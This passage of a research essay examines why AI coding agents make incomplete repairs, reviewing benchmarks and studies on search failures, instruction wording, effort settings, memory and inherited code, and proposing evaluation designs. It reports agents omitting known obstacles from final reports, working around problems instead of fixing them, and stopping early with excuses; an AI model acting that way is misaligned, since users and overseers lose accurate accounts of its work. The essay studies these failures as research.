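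Soon after the post appeared, another reader pointed out that Anthropic had reported improvements in many of these behaviours when it announced a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. Neither a company's announcement nor one user's impressions can establish whether training on approval had taught the earlier models to leave things out.

Tasks with a known obstacle, such as a missing file, would allow a cleaner test. An agent blocked by the obstacle has at least encountered it, so if its final message doesn't mention the problem, ignorance is a less likely reason than in Greenblatt's examples. If the agent mentioned the obstacle only when instructed to, that would suggest it can report obstacles but doesn't always do so by default, though not why. To find out whether training on approval is responsible, researchers could train two copies of an agent on the same blocked tasks, one on the approval of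 judges who read only the final message and the other on the approval of judges who also read the record of the run. They could then count how often each copy leaves out an obstacle that appears in its own record.

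## Explanations other than the training signal

An agent might repair only the shop's invoice page even if training didn't teach it to stop there. It may be unable to find the other callers, or nobody may have asked it to look. A setting may limit how much it thinks, or it may find the callers early in a long task and later lose track of them. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and whether that remedy works is some evidence for or against the explanation.

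### Finding the affected places

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, measured how often agents fail because they never reach the code that needs changing. They took 16,758 recorded runs by seven models and compared the code each agent opened and edited with the code the developers had changed. For files, the score is

$$R_{\text{search}} = \frac{|F^* \cap F|}{|F^*|}$$

where $F^*$ is the set of files the developers changed and $F$ is the set the agent opened. Two similar scores cover the functions the agent read and the functions it edited.

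A failed run counts as a search failure if the agent opened fewer than half of the right files. If the agent opened enough of the files but saw fewer than half of the right functions, the run counts as a reading failure. If it saw enough of the functions but edited fewer than half of them, the run counts as having the wrong target. In the remaining failures, the agent edited enough of the right functions but still wrote a wrong patch. PolyBench Verified, the second benchmark in the table, includes Java, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python.

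| Model and benchmark | Search | Reading | Wrong target | Right functions, wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 7% | 4% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-bench Verified | 9% | 11% | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | 19% | 41% | 9% | 31% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, PolyBench Verified | 28% | 40% | 11% | 21% |

Finding the right code is a minor obstacle for the stronger models on SWE-bench, but it accounts for most of their failures on PolyBench. One possible reason is that models remember some of the SWE-bench fixes, which would make the code easier to find.

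The cut-off at one half could hide missed locations, because the developers changed 2.1 functions per task on average, and an agent that edits one function out of two counts as having reached the right code. But when Kim and colleagues raised the cut-off to 0.7, wrong patches to the right functions were still the most common failure on SWE-bench for all five stronger models. A more serious limitation is that the study classifies only failed runs, so it would leave out a patch like A, which passes its tests.

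Kim and colleagues also tried helping GPT-5 with its search. Whenever it opened a file that the developers had changed, a message confirmed that the file was relevant. GPT-5 opened at least one such file in 490 of the 500 tasks. Its success rate rose by 4.6 points from 66%, a net gain equivalent to turning about one in seven failures into successes.

Maple, a search tool that Nashid and colleagues built for their study of 404 bugs, gives more extensive help. It lists a project's classes and functions, and an agent can request any of them by name, search for a piece of code or view the folder structure. Nashid and colleagues gave Maple to their two weaker agents on 82 of the bugs. With Maple, Gemini CLI edited every file the developers had changed on 48 bugs, up from 42 without it, and repaired 47 bugs, up from 39. Qwen Code, which used Maple to retrieve code less often, repaired 26, up from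 24.

With Maple, however, six of Gemini CLI's patches failed to compile, up from one, and the average patch broke more tests. Nashid and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the code encouraged more ambitious repairs. They didn't test Maple with the two stronger agents. With only 82 bugs, luck could account for part of the gain. Maple doesn't trace which functions call which, so an agent still has to decide to search for callers.

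More information helps models fix code, but only to a limited extent. The Decoder reports on an experiment that controlled how much of the necessary code a model could see. Repair rates rose sharply only once the model could see more than half of it, and irrelevant extra code did little harm. Better context helped much less on harder tasks. This is consistent with 1Password's security study, in which most patches were defective even with carefully vetted guidance.

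Lack of ability therefore explains some incomplete repairs, especially by weaker agents and in unfamiliar projects. Stronger models also had smaller gaps on SpecBench. Lack of ability is a poor explanation for patch A, because every agent in these studies could run a text search for `round_total`, but a better one for the stored totals, which that search would miss.

### What the request calls for

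An agent that can find all the affected places may not look for them unless told to. Some of the clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a study of the opposite mistake, editing code that needs no repair. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) applied the developers' fixes to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the original bug reports. The right response was to leave the code alone, although agents could still add tests or documentation.

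The five models made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each one correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
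| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if it is gone, change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug didn't help, although it led Claude to recognise more often that the bug was gone. The improvement came from telling them that changing nothing was an acceptable result. ETH SRI, the research group behind the study, reports a larger jump, from 24% to 77%, for GPT-5.4 mini on a different set of tasks.

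These figures concern needless edits, so they don't show that an instruction would make repairs more complete. In a second experiment in the same paper, which comes closer to testing this, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a wrong patch from a weaker model to the code in 150 tasks before the agent started. With only the bug report, Claude left the code unchanged in 71% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%, even though the code still needed repair. Adding the instruction that had worked so well against needless edits raised these figures to 81% and 94%.

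The faulty patches also made a correct repair less likely. Starting from a faulty patch with only the bug report, Claude resolved 9% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini 5%, compared with 27% and 24% when they started from the original code.

This could happen in the invented shop if someone had already applied patch A when the owner's original complaint reached a second agent. The agent would reproduce the order from the complaint, see ¥1,099 on the invoice and conclude that the bug was gone. If it had been told to change nothing in that case, it would leave the refunds wrong. Gloaguen and colleagues don't report how many of the 150 patches had removed the reported symptom in this way, because they required only that the patches fail the tests.

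Other general instructions involve similar trade-offs. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that receive both valid and mistaken complaints while they work. Instructions to stand firm led one model to leave its code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports. A method in which the model recorded what it had tested and then replied reduced needless edits, and the model still attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports.

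Prompts can also fail to correct a misreading of the request. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its interpretation or its tests before editing. At best, this reduced unnoticed wrong repairs from 19 of 50 tasks to 16.

Sometimes a narrow repair is the right one. Users often ask for small changes because they are easier to review and less likely to disturb other work. An agent that receives such a request can make the small change and mention the remaining faults in its report.

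Agents make some unneeded edits, though perhaps fewer than their reputation suggests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examines 7,660 successful runs and estimates that about 11% of the code units in an average patch are unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers did. But the researchers judged whether code was needed mainly by running the task's tests, so an edit that corrected refund code the tests don't cover could count as unneeded.

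An agent that works better after one extra sentence of instruction already had the necessary ability, but the improvement doesn't show why it needed the sentence. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the needless edits to training, because nearly all training tasks require a change. They didn't compare models trained on different tasks, so their explanation is a plausible guess. Training on narrow checks could likewise produce an agent that looks for other callers only when told to.

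### Effort settings

Many coding agents have a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed the change on April 7 after complaints, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

The most detailed complaint was an audit of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. The figures appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), a document posted by benvanik. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the audit to Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group.

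| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

In the first period, Claude usually read related files and searched the project for other uses of the code before editing. Later, it often read only the file it was about to change, or edited the file without reading it. It also used the word "simplest" more often, in several cases while working around a problem instead of fixing it. An agent that works this way will probably miss other code that calls what it changed, although the audit didn't count incomplete fixes.

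The lower default can't explain most of the decline, because reads per edit had already fallen from 5.2 to 2.8 by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the default was lowered. In a reply to the audit, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, pointed to an earlier change, on February 9, which let the model decide how long to think. The audit estimates that the typical length of Claude's thinking had fallen by about two-thirds by late February, which fits that date better. But the February 9 change arrived with a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the audit may partly be comparing two models with different training.

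The audit has other weaknesses. Claude wrote it from one user's logs, and the first period contains only about 1,200 edits, against roughly 15,000 in the last. The user also went from running one to three sessions at once in February to ten or more in March. A script for catching premature stops and excuses triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before, but the user wrote it in response to those incidents, so the lack of earlier triggers is weak evidence.

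Anthropic found two other faults. A bug introduced on March 26 deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and an instruction to write less, added on April 16, lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation. Neither explains much of what the audit found, because its data end on April 1.

Raising the model's reasoning effort made little difference in a controlled test. When Gloaguen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini at four effort levels, the share of already-fixed tasks it left alone rose only from 61.5% to 65.8%, which is within the margin of error. More thinking might still help an agent notice missing changes, because finding them usually takes more searching than confirming that a bug is gone.

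Low effort can also come from training. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computing power. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, said that pressure to be concise can lead models to do less than users asked. In that case, the low effort would come from training that discourages long answers rather than from gaps in the tests.

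### Losing track during long work

A bug deleted Claude's reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude kept working in those sessions with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Long tasks can cause similar problems without a bug, because an agent can overlook early findings as later ones accumulate.

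Kim and colleagues found signs of this in the 914 SWE-bench failures where one of the agent programs had edited the right functions. In 40% of them, the agent overwrote its own progress or kept reworking the same code without settling on a fix. That share rose from 22% in the shortest quarter of runs to 64% in the longest, but harder tasks also take longer, and agents spoiled nearly correct edits as often in short runs as in long ones. In five cases, the agent wrote exactly the developers' patch and later destroyed it. Kim and colleagues classed only 7% of the 914 failures as incomplete fixes, a category on which their two annotators often disagreed.

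In *StateHarness*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy, a program of the same name that runs alongside an agent and prompts it to keep notes outside the conversation. The notes record the current problem, important findings, links between pieces of code and unfinished work. Before the agent changes how other code calls a function, or deletes a file, StateHarness searches for callers, tests and documents that the edit might affect. The agent inspects each one and records what it did. Before finishing, it must return to any it hasn't dealt with.

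Zou and colleagues compared Claude Code with and without StateHarness on two benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model in both setups. In the first benchmark, agents reorganised code through a chain of related requests. In the second, they fixed a series of bugs in the same project.

| Measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganising code: requested changes correct | 94.6% | 95.9% |
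| Reorganising code: related places updated | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| – Imports | 82.7% | 94.4% |
| – Calls | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| – Documentation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Reorganising code: whole chains completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Series of bugs: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| Series of bugs: inconsistencies left behind | 60 | 43 |
| Series of bugs: regressions | 16 | 23 |

The requested changes hardly improved, while the related places improved a good deal, as we would expect if the agent had been forgetting those places. But calls, the closest match to the shop's refunds and receipts, didn't improve. The chain percentages match 5 and 6 out of 17, so that gain may come from a single chain. StateHarness also took about 38% longer on the first benchmark and 28% longer on the second.

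The rise in regressions suggests that following up more consequences can also break more code. In one case, StateHarness prevented such damage. Two agents made the same broad repair to sqlglot, a library that translates database queries. The agent without StateHarness ran only the tests for the reported problem and stopped, leaving ten regressions. The agent with StateHarness reran related tests, found a failure and narrowed its repair.

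Forgetting can't explain every problem the agent left unfixed. In a data compression task, the agent recorded that its results had missed their targets and that more adjustment might help, then stopped anyway.

StateHarness combines notes with searches and reminders, so the improvement doesn't prove that memory was the problem. A program that finds affected documents would also help an agent that had never thought to look for them.

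### Separating the explanations

Each explanation implies a different remedy. If agents can't find the affected places, a list of those places should help much more than a general instruction to look for them. If agents only need to be asked, the general instruction should be enough. If the problem is too little effort, a higher effort setting should reduce omissions even when the request stays the same. If agents lose track as they work, omissions should be concentrated in long runs, where notes should help most.

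A successful remedy wouldn't rule out training as the cause, because a good instruction can overcome a habit that training created. Researchers would also have to vary the training to test that.

Researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same repair tasks, with requests that describe only the symptom. One copy would earn reward for passing tests of the reported symptom, and the other for passing tests of every required consequence. Both rewards should give partial credit, so that the second copy still earns something when it misses one consequence.

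The researchers would then give both copies and the untrained base model a set of new bugs, each with two versions of the request. One version would name all the further consequences and the other would leave them unnamed. Everything else would stay the same, including tools, access to data and effort settings. If $M$ is the share of further required changes that a model misses, the effect of narrow checks compared with full ones is

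$$E = (M_{\text{narrow, unnamed}} - M_{\text{narrow, named}}) - (M_{\text{full, unnamed}} - M_{\text{full, named}})$$

Subtracting the results for named consequences removes the changes each copy can't make even when told about them. The next table uses invented figures for $M$ to show the results different causes would produce.

| Cause of the omissions | Base, unnamed | Narrow, unnamed | Full, unnamed | All three, named |
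|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models can't make the changes | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The models can't find the places, or need someone to ask | 60% | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Narrow checks fail to teach the model to look | 60% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Narrow checks teach the model to stop early | 40% | 60% | 20% | 10% |

$E$ is zero in the first two rows and 40 points in the last two, which can be distinguished only by comparison with the base model. If the narrow copy misses more than the base model, training has made the omissions worse, as the strong form of the hypothesis predicts. If both miss the same amount, the model had the habit before this training, perhaps from imitating human patches.

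A third version of the request could tell the model to check for other effects without naming any. In the second row, this would help a model that only needed to be asked, but not one that couldn't find the affected places. It would also show what the full copy had learned. If the narrow copy then did as well as the full copy, the two had differed in whether they looked for other effects. If the full copy still did better, full checks had probably also made the model better at finding them.

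To test the other two explanations, the researchers could repeat the trial at low and high effort and on short and long tasks. Records of each run would show whether a model never opened an affected file or opened it and later left it unchanged. Some requests should limit the repair to one page, in case full checks teach a model to ignore such limits. Each copy would need several training runs, because results can vary between runs on identical tasks.

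## What incomplete repairs cost later work

Suppose the invented shop has accepted patch A, and the owner asks for a monthly statement that totals each customer's orders. An agent would naturally use the shared rounding function, so the statement would show ¥1,098.90. If the developers had corrected that function in the first repair, the same code would have given the right total.

Most benchmarks can't measure how an incomplete repair affects later work. They grade a patch, discard it and start the next task from the developers' code, so an omission that the tests miss has no effect on later tasks. Letting an agent continue from its own patches only partly solves the problem, because if it fails a later task, the cause may be its earlier patches or the difficulty of the task itself.

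In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by running each later task from both starting points. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three changes each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects.

### The same task from two histories

The agent attempts each later task once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. The request, model, time limits and hidden tests are the same in both runs. Each run is a new session, so the agent inherits code but no memory of writing it. If $Y$ is 1 when a run succeeds and 0 when it fails, the effect of the agent's own history is the average over all later tasks of

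$$Y_{\text{agent's history}} - Y_{\text{developers' history}}$$

A negative average means that agents do worse when they build on their own patches.

Pan and colleagues also needed to know that a failing earlier test was the agent's fault. Developers sometimes change their minds, so a later patch can break an earlier test on purpose. The researchers therefore replayed the developers' three patches in order. After each patch, they ran the tests for that change and for every change before it:

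| Code | Tests it must pass |
|---|---|
| After the first patch | $T_1$ |
| After the second patch | $T_1$ and $T_2$ |
| After the third patch | $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ |

They kept a sequence only if it passed at every step. In six sequences, they first removed earlier tests that the third change had deliberately made obsolete. The developers' code passes all the remaining tests, so if the agent's version fails one, the cause is something the agent did or failed to do.

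The experiment covered five coding systems, including Claude Code, each with two models. This produced 1,996 pairs of runs on later tasks.

### Failures that agents inherit

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from code left by their own earlier work than in the comparison run. The rate was lower in all ten combinations of system and model, by 0.5 to 9.5 points. On the first task of each sequence, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The gap also widened from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

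When the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. The table divides the later tasks by the state in which the agent had left the code.

| Agent's inherited code | Tasks | All tests pass, developers' history | All tests pass, agent's history | Difference in points | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
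| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and the new task isn't already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Two-thirds of the inherited starting points already failed earlier tests. Much of the 14.0-point gap follows from this by definition, because an agent that inherits code that fails a test has to fix that code to succeed. Nobody asked the agents to make these repairs, and they couldn't see the tests, so the 1.9% is a poor measure of whether they could have made them. In a real project, the earlier tests would usually be in the codebase, where an agent could run them. Pan and colleagues recommend running them after every change.

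The new task alone is a fairer comparison. Tasks that started with inherited failures account for about 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost there.

Many of these failures were more basic than a missed caller. Agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks. In 28% of the starting points that failed earlier tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In another 38%, the code ran but behaved incorrectly. A further 26% involved missing names or incorrectly called functions, though some of these may only reflect names the developers happened to choose. The 5.6-point loss therefore comes mostly from failed work in general, and the study doesn't isolate the share that comes from incomplete fixes.

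One inherited failure occurred in `python_unidiff`, a library that reads diffs. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a way to load a diff from text. It lost the line-ending characters when it split the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent reused its faulty method and failed that task too.

When the same agent started from the developers' code, it converted the text as their first patch had, and it passed. That code gave it a correct example to follow, so some of the measured gap may exist because the developers' code helped, not because the agent's code did harm.

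### A rule for the whole module

A patch can also pass its tests but cause problems later. The `parse_crontab` library reads schedules for cron, a program that runs jobs at set times. The first task was to make the library work under Python 3, which replaced the function `xrange` with `range`.

The developers updated the whole module with a few lines at the top of the file, which make `xrange` another name for `range` under Python 3 and define `_number_types` as the types that count as numbers. Claude Code, again with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrote only the outdated lines that its task exercised, all inside the function `next`.

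Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code from the project's history then used `xrange` and `_number_types`. The third task was to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays, and the agent solved it when it started from the developers' code. Its own version didn't define the two names, so Python stopped with an error in code unrelated to weekdays, and 8 of the 10 tests failed.

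Like patch A, the agent's patch did not change the shared rule. But it may have been complete when the agent wrote it, if nothing else in the module needed the old names yet. In that case, it became incomplete only when new code needed them, as the Linux memory fix became incomplete when developers added the NDS32 architecture.

The example probably exaggerates the practical harm. The developers could use `xrange` in new code because they had already defined it. In a project with the agent's patch, a programmer who used `xrange` under Python 3 would have seen the error as soon as the code ran. Pan and colleagues also don't explain how the later code got into the agent's version, given that their method applies only the selected patches and omits the commits between them.

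### When the earlier tests still pass

Building on their own code rarely put agents at a disadvantage if that code had passed all the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues removed tasks that an earlier patch had already solved and found no measurable disadvantage on the remaining 619. Agents solved 53 of these tasks only when starting from their own history and 36 only when starting from the developers' history.

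When all tests count, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.5 to +6.1 points, so a substantial disadvantage is unlikely. For the new task alone, the interval is −3.8 to +1.6 points, so a modest disadvantage is possible.

This is good evidence against the idea that agents' code is generally harder to build on. It also suggests that an omission the tests don't catch usually does little harm to the next task or two. Patch A, for example, wouldn't make it harder to add a login page. But customers would still receive the wrong refunds, which the study wouldn't capture because it measures only the effect on later programming work.

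Pan and colleagues also looked for features of the earlier patches that might predict later problems. They found no clear link between later failures and changing different files from the ones the developers changed, although 36 failures are too few to rule one out. Agents did better, and used about 14% fewer tokens, when their earlier patch had already reached functions that the next task needed to change. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and an agent couldn't know in advance which functions the next task would need to change.

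Omissions have few chances to cause problems in this benchmark. Half of the projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the developers' typical patch changes 17 lines in one file, so a fault has few distant callers to affect. Each sequence has three changes, so an omission in the first patch can disrupt at most two later tasks, and 55 of the 200 later tasks don't depend on the earlier changes.

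Problems with the code itself may take more than three changes to build up. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own programs over three to eight steps. In 77% of runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complex. The researchers didn't run the same steps starting from cleaner code, so their results don't show how much this hindered later work.

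The two models in SWE-Maintain were inexpensive. GPT-5.6 Luna is the cheapest of three models in its series, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 is the smaller model in its family, though *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that it beat the larger one on independent tests. A stronger model would probably fail fewer first tasks and so carry fewer failures into later ones.

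### Chains of related bugs

Stronger models also did worse on their own code in *ChainSWE*, a benchmark by Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026). It has 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains. The fixes within a chain change some of the same files, functions or classes. ChainSWE also runs every bug starting from the developers' code, although Pan and colleagues write that it can't separate a task's difficulty from the effect of inherited code.

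Averaged over seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the developers' code and 36.5% when they started from their own. A fix counted only if existing tests also kept passing, so this 22.4-point gap is more comparable to SWE-Maintain's 14.0-point gap than to its 5.6-point one. The gap widened over the chain of bugs. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 62.5% on the first bug to 28.2% on the third when it started from its own code, but rose from 61.2% to 75.9% when it started from the developers' code.

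The size of the gap is uncertain, however. An appendix breaks the same comparison down by bug source, and no source has a gap larger than 10.8 points. Those figures can't produce an overall gap of 22.4 points, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Jin and colleagues then examined 663 failures on later bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the bug when it started from the developers' code. The researchers attribute all 318 failures to the earlier patches. Some must be due to chance, because an agent can fail to fix a bug on one attempt and succeed on another, starting from the same code.

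Among failures that could be traced to a single file, edits missing from earlier patches outnumbered unneeded edits by about nine to one. In one chain of issues from MONAI, the medical-imaging library, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two mentioned in the issue. A later test then failed, even though the agent had correctly changed the file that the later bug concerned.

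This is the most direct evidence that incomplete repairs disrupt later work. But the nine-to-one ratio compares only missing edits with unneeded ones, so it excludes edits made in the right place with the wrong logic. In *SWE-Milestone*, where agents build a series of features on their own code, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to review how errors spread. The model attributed about 57% of these events to faulty logic, so omissions may be a minority of the mistakes that agents carry into later work.

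### Unfinished work that looks finished

A later agent could still complete an unfinished repair if someone repeated the original request. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-Residual* with 198 attempts that earlier agents had submitted as complete but that still failed hidden tests. They gave five newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, the original request and the unfinished work, with no hint that anything was wrong.

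On tasks from DeepSWE, which mostly involve adding features to real projects, the median unfinished attempt passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet agents that took over unfinished attempts succeeded 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points less often than when they started from the original code. In 59% to 88% of their failed runs, depending on the model, the same tests were failing at the end as at the start. One agent inspected the inherited changes, ran the project's tests and submitted the work without editing a file. It had passed the 11 tests that were still failing when it started from the original code instead.

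Li and colleagues conclude that agents decide what remains to be done from the work they inherit, instead of checking that work against the request. If so, an omission in an accepted patch may do little harm to unrelated tasks but still be hard to fix. When a patch is in doubt, starting again from the original code may work better than asking another agent to finish the patch.

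## How to score a repair on all its consequences

An evaluation can detect unfinished work only if someone has first written down what finished work includes. Most coding benchmarks rely on the developers' tests for this, and those tests mainly cover the reported problem. A fuller evaluation could reuse much of what benchmarks already do. The table shows which parts exist and which someone would have to add.

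| Step | Existing parts | Proposed additions |
|---|---|---|
| List the required consequences | Datasets of code that changed together | Stored data, documents and outside programs |
| Write a check for each one | Hidden tests and judged checklists | At least one check for every item on the list |
| Test the checks | Runs on the original program, the reference patch and sometimes other patches | A deliberately incomplete patch for each item |
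| Withhold the list from the agent | Hidden tests | A record of how the agent could have discovered each item |
| Score the repair | Separate results for new behaviour and regressions | Completeness, its gap from the visible result, and a score for the final report |
| Compare with people | Reference patches | Fresh human patches scored on the same list |

### Listing the required changes

The developers' own patch is the obvious starting point for listing the changes a repair needs, but programmers often put unrelated work in the same commit. Software engineers call these commits tangled. If a commit that fixes a bug also renames a few functions, a list copied from it would penalise an agent for leaving the names alone.

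In *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis*, Yan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, ALEXANDRIA, from bug fixes that other researchers had separated by hand from unrelated changes. They turned its 910 commits from 25 Java projects into 4,405 tasks. In each task, a tool receives one changed method and ranks the others by how likely the change is to affect them. Their tool, ATHENA, combines a neural network's measure of how similar two methods are with a map of which methods depend on each other. It put an affected method among its first ten suggestions in 81% of tasks.

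Finding one affected method is much easier than finding them all. ATHENA scored only 35% on mean average precision, which depends on how highly a tool ranks all the affected methods, not just the first.

ALEXANDRIA doesn't record which change fixed the bug and which ones followed from it. It also leaves out new methods and any changes to classes and fields (a class's variables). Stengg, Macho and Pinzger filled these gaps in a smaller dataset, CONSTANTINOPLE, described in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026). It has 1,931 changed pieces of code from 263 commits in 22 of the projects. They labelled 498 as seed changes, which fix the reported bug directly, and 1,327 as impacted changes, which became necessary because of a seed change. For example, if a method starts sorting its results differently, any caller that relied on the old order has to change too. The other 106 changes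 had nothing to do with the bug, despite the earlier untangling.

That is more than two impacted changes for every seed change. But the ratio overstates how far a typical fix spreads, because Stengg and colleagues dropped 117 of the 400 commits they examined for having no seed changes or no impacted changes.

They also tested how well software can predict the impacted changes from the seed changes. A program that lists everything directly connected to the seed changes found 24% of the impacted code on average, and 16% of what it listed was right. The best method passed that list and the bug report through three prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It found 34% of the impacted code, and 33% of its answers were right, for an F1 score (which combines the two measures) of 29%. The model is old and cheap, and it couldn't read the rest of the project. A current agent with a search tool would probably do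 better.

A third resource, the *edit2ripple* task in *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026), works with whole files. A search tool receives one edited file, the edit and its purpose, then ranks the other files that the edit affects. One example comes from clap, a Rust library for reading command-line options. The edit lets the parser handle several default values, and the correct answers are the file that defines the options and a file of tests. Qin and Xie checked that no query contained the path of a correct file, the final patch or the identifier of the commit that fixed the problem.

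| Resource | Size | What the tool starts from | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALEXANDRIA | 910 commits, 4,405 tasks | One changed method | An affected method in the top 10 in 81% of tasks |
| CONSTANTINOPLE | 263 commits, 1,931 labelled changes | All seed changes and the bug report | 34% of impacted code found, 33% of answers right |
| edit2ripple | 58 tasks, 99 correct files | One edit and its purpose | 71% of correct files in the top 20, 49% in the top 5 |

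The ALEXANDRIA result is from 2024, and the edit2ripple results come from search methods that rank files once, without exploring the project as an agent would. None of the three results involves writing a patch. In all three, the right answer is whatever the developers changed, so a place they missed counts as needing no change. Qin and Xie warn that some useful files may have no label.

Later fixes for the same bug can supply some of what the first patch missed, but they often add nothing new. About 17% of the bug reports behind ALEXANDRIA link to more than one commit, and Stengg and colleagues found 37 such reports in their sample. The commits contained identical code changes in 20 of them, and a later commit repeated part of an earlier one in another 7. The commits dealt with different aspects of the bug in only 10 cases, so somebody has to read each follow-up before adding it to the list.

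Follow-ups also take time to appear, typically about six months for incomplete security fixes. By then, a new model may have been trained on both patches. A benchmark could combine old bugs that have known follow-ups with recent bugs that don't, and report the two groups separately. A much higher score on the old bugs would suggest that the agent had memorized some of the fixes.

Dependency analysis can add places that no developer changed. In the invented shop, a search for callers of `round_total` would find refunds even if the developers' patch had corrected only the invoice page. The low precision of such searches matters less here than in the CONSTANTINOPLE results, where a caller counts as a false alarm if the developers left it alone. The repair might still break a caller that doesn't need to change, so that caller belongs on the list as protected behaviour.

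None of these datasets covers the stored totals, the manual or the accounting program. To find consequences like these, the people building the evaluation could run the shop's software on a month of typical orders and record every table, file and message that contains a yen total. The shop's maintainers could then add anything the run missed.

Experts won't fully agree on the list. When three researchers labelled the same 100 commits for CONSTANTINOPLE, two researchers shared, on average, 56% of the items that either had chosen. Some of this disagreement was about which changes were seeds and which were impacted, which wouldn't affect a completeness score because a complete repair needs both. For the rest, a sensible rule would be to keep an item if at least two of three reviewers call it required, and to publish the disputed items separately.

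### Writing a check for each item

A fair check tests what the repaired program does, regardless of how it was repaired. For refunds, a script could cancel a ¥1,099 order and read the amount returned. For the export, it could run the nightly job and pass the file to a small stand-in for the accounting program, which should book ¥1,099. For the stored totals, it could load a copy of last year's database, install the patch and look up an old order as a clerk would. If only the shop's own pages read those totals, this check would rightly accept both a patch that rewrites the old values and one that corrects them whenever it reads them.

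Developers' tests usually need editing before they are this tolerant. In *WideSWE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 120 tasks that each require changes in at least two repositories (separately stored projects). They edited the hidden tests to remove requirements for particular helper names, file locations or error wording unless the task called for them. They also removed tests of features that the developers had added but nobody had requested. For example, one original test required a certain type of error and certain words in its message, and the revised test checks only the type.

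The second rule could easily remove the consequences that a completeness score should measure, since users rarely mention those either. A workable test is to keep an item if it follows from the request and something the agent can find. The shop's owner complained about yen totals, and the code shows that refunds use the same faulty function, so refunds stay on the list. If the developers had also added a setting that lets the owner choose how to round, it should come off the list, because neither the complaint nor the code would imply it.

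Some items are hard to check by running a program. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for changes to documentation, records an attempt to turn instructions into executable tests. A test could fail because of a page the patch hadn't touched, a problem with the environment or an assumption by the test's author, so its result was weak evidence about the patch. The researchers switched to checklists that a model applies. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) evaluates very large changes, which average 17.6 files, using structural checks, evidence about which functions call which, and checklists, without running any tests.

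Scoring can also combine tests with checklists. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. Each task has about 18 tests for regressions and 17 checklist items written by engineers. On the tests alone, every model in the comparison would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. When the mandatory checklist items also counted, no model passed more than 49%.

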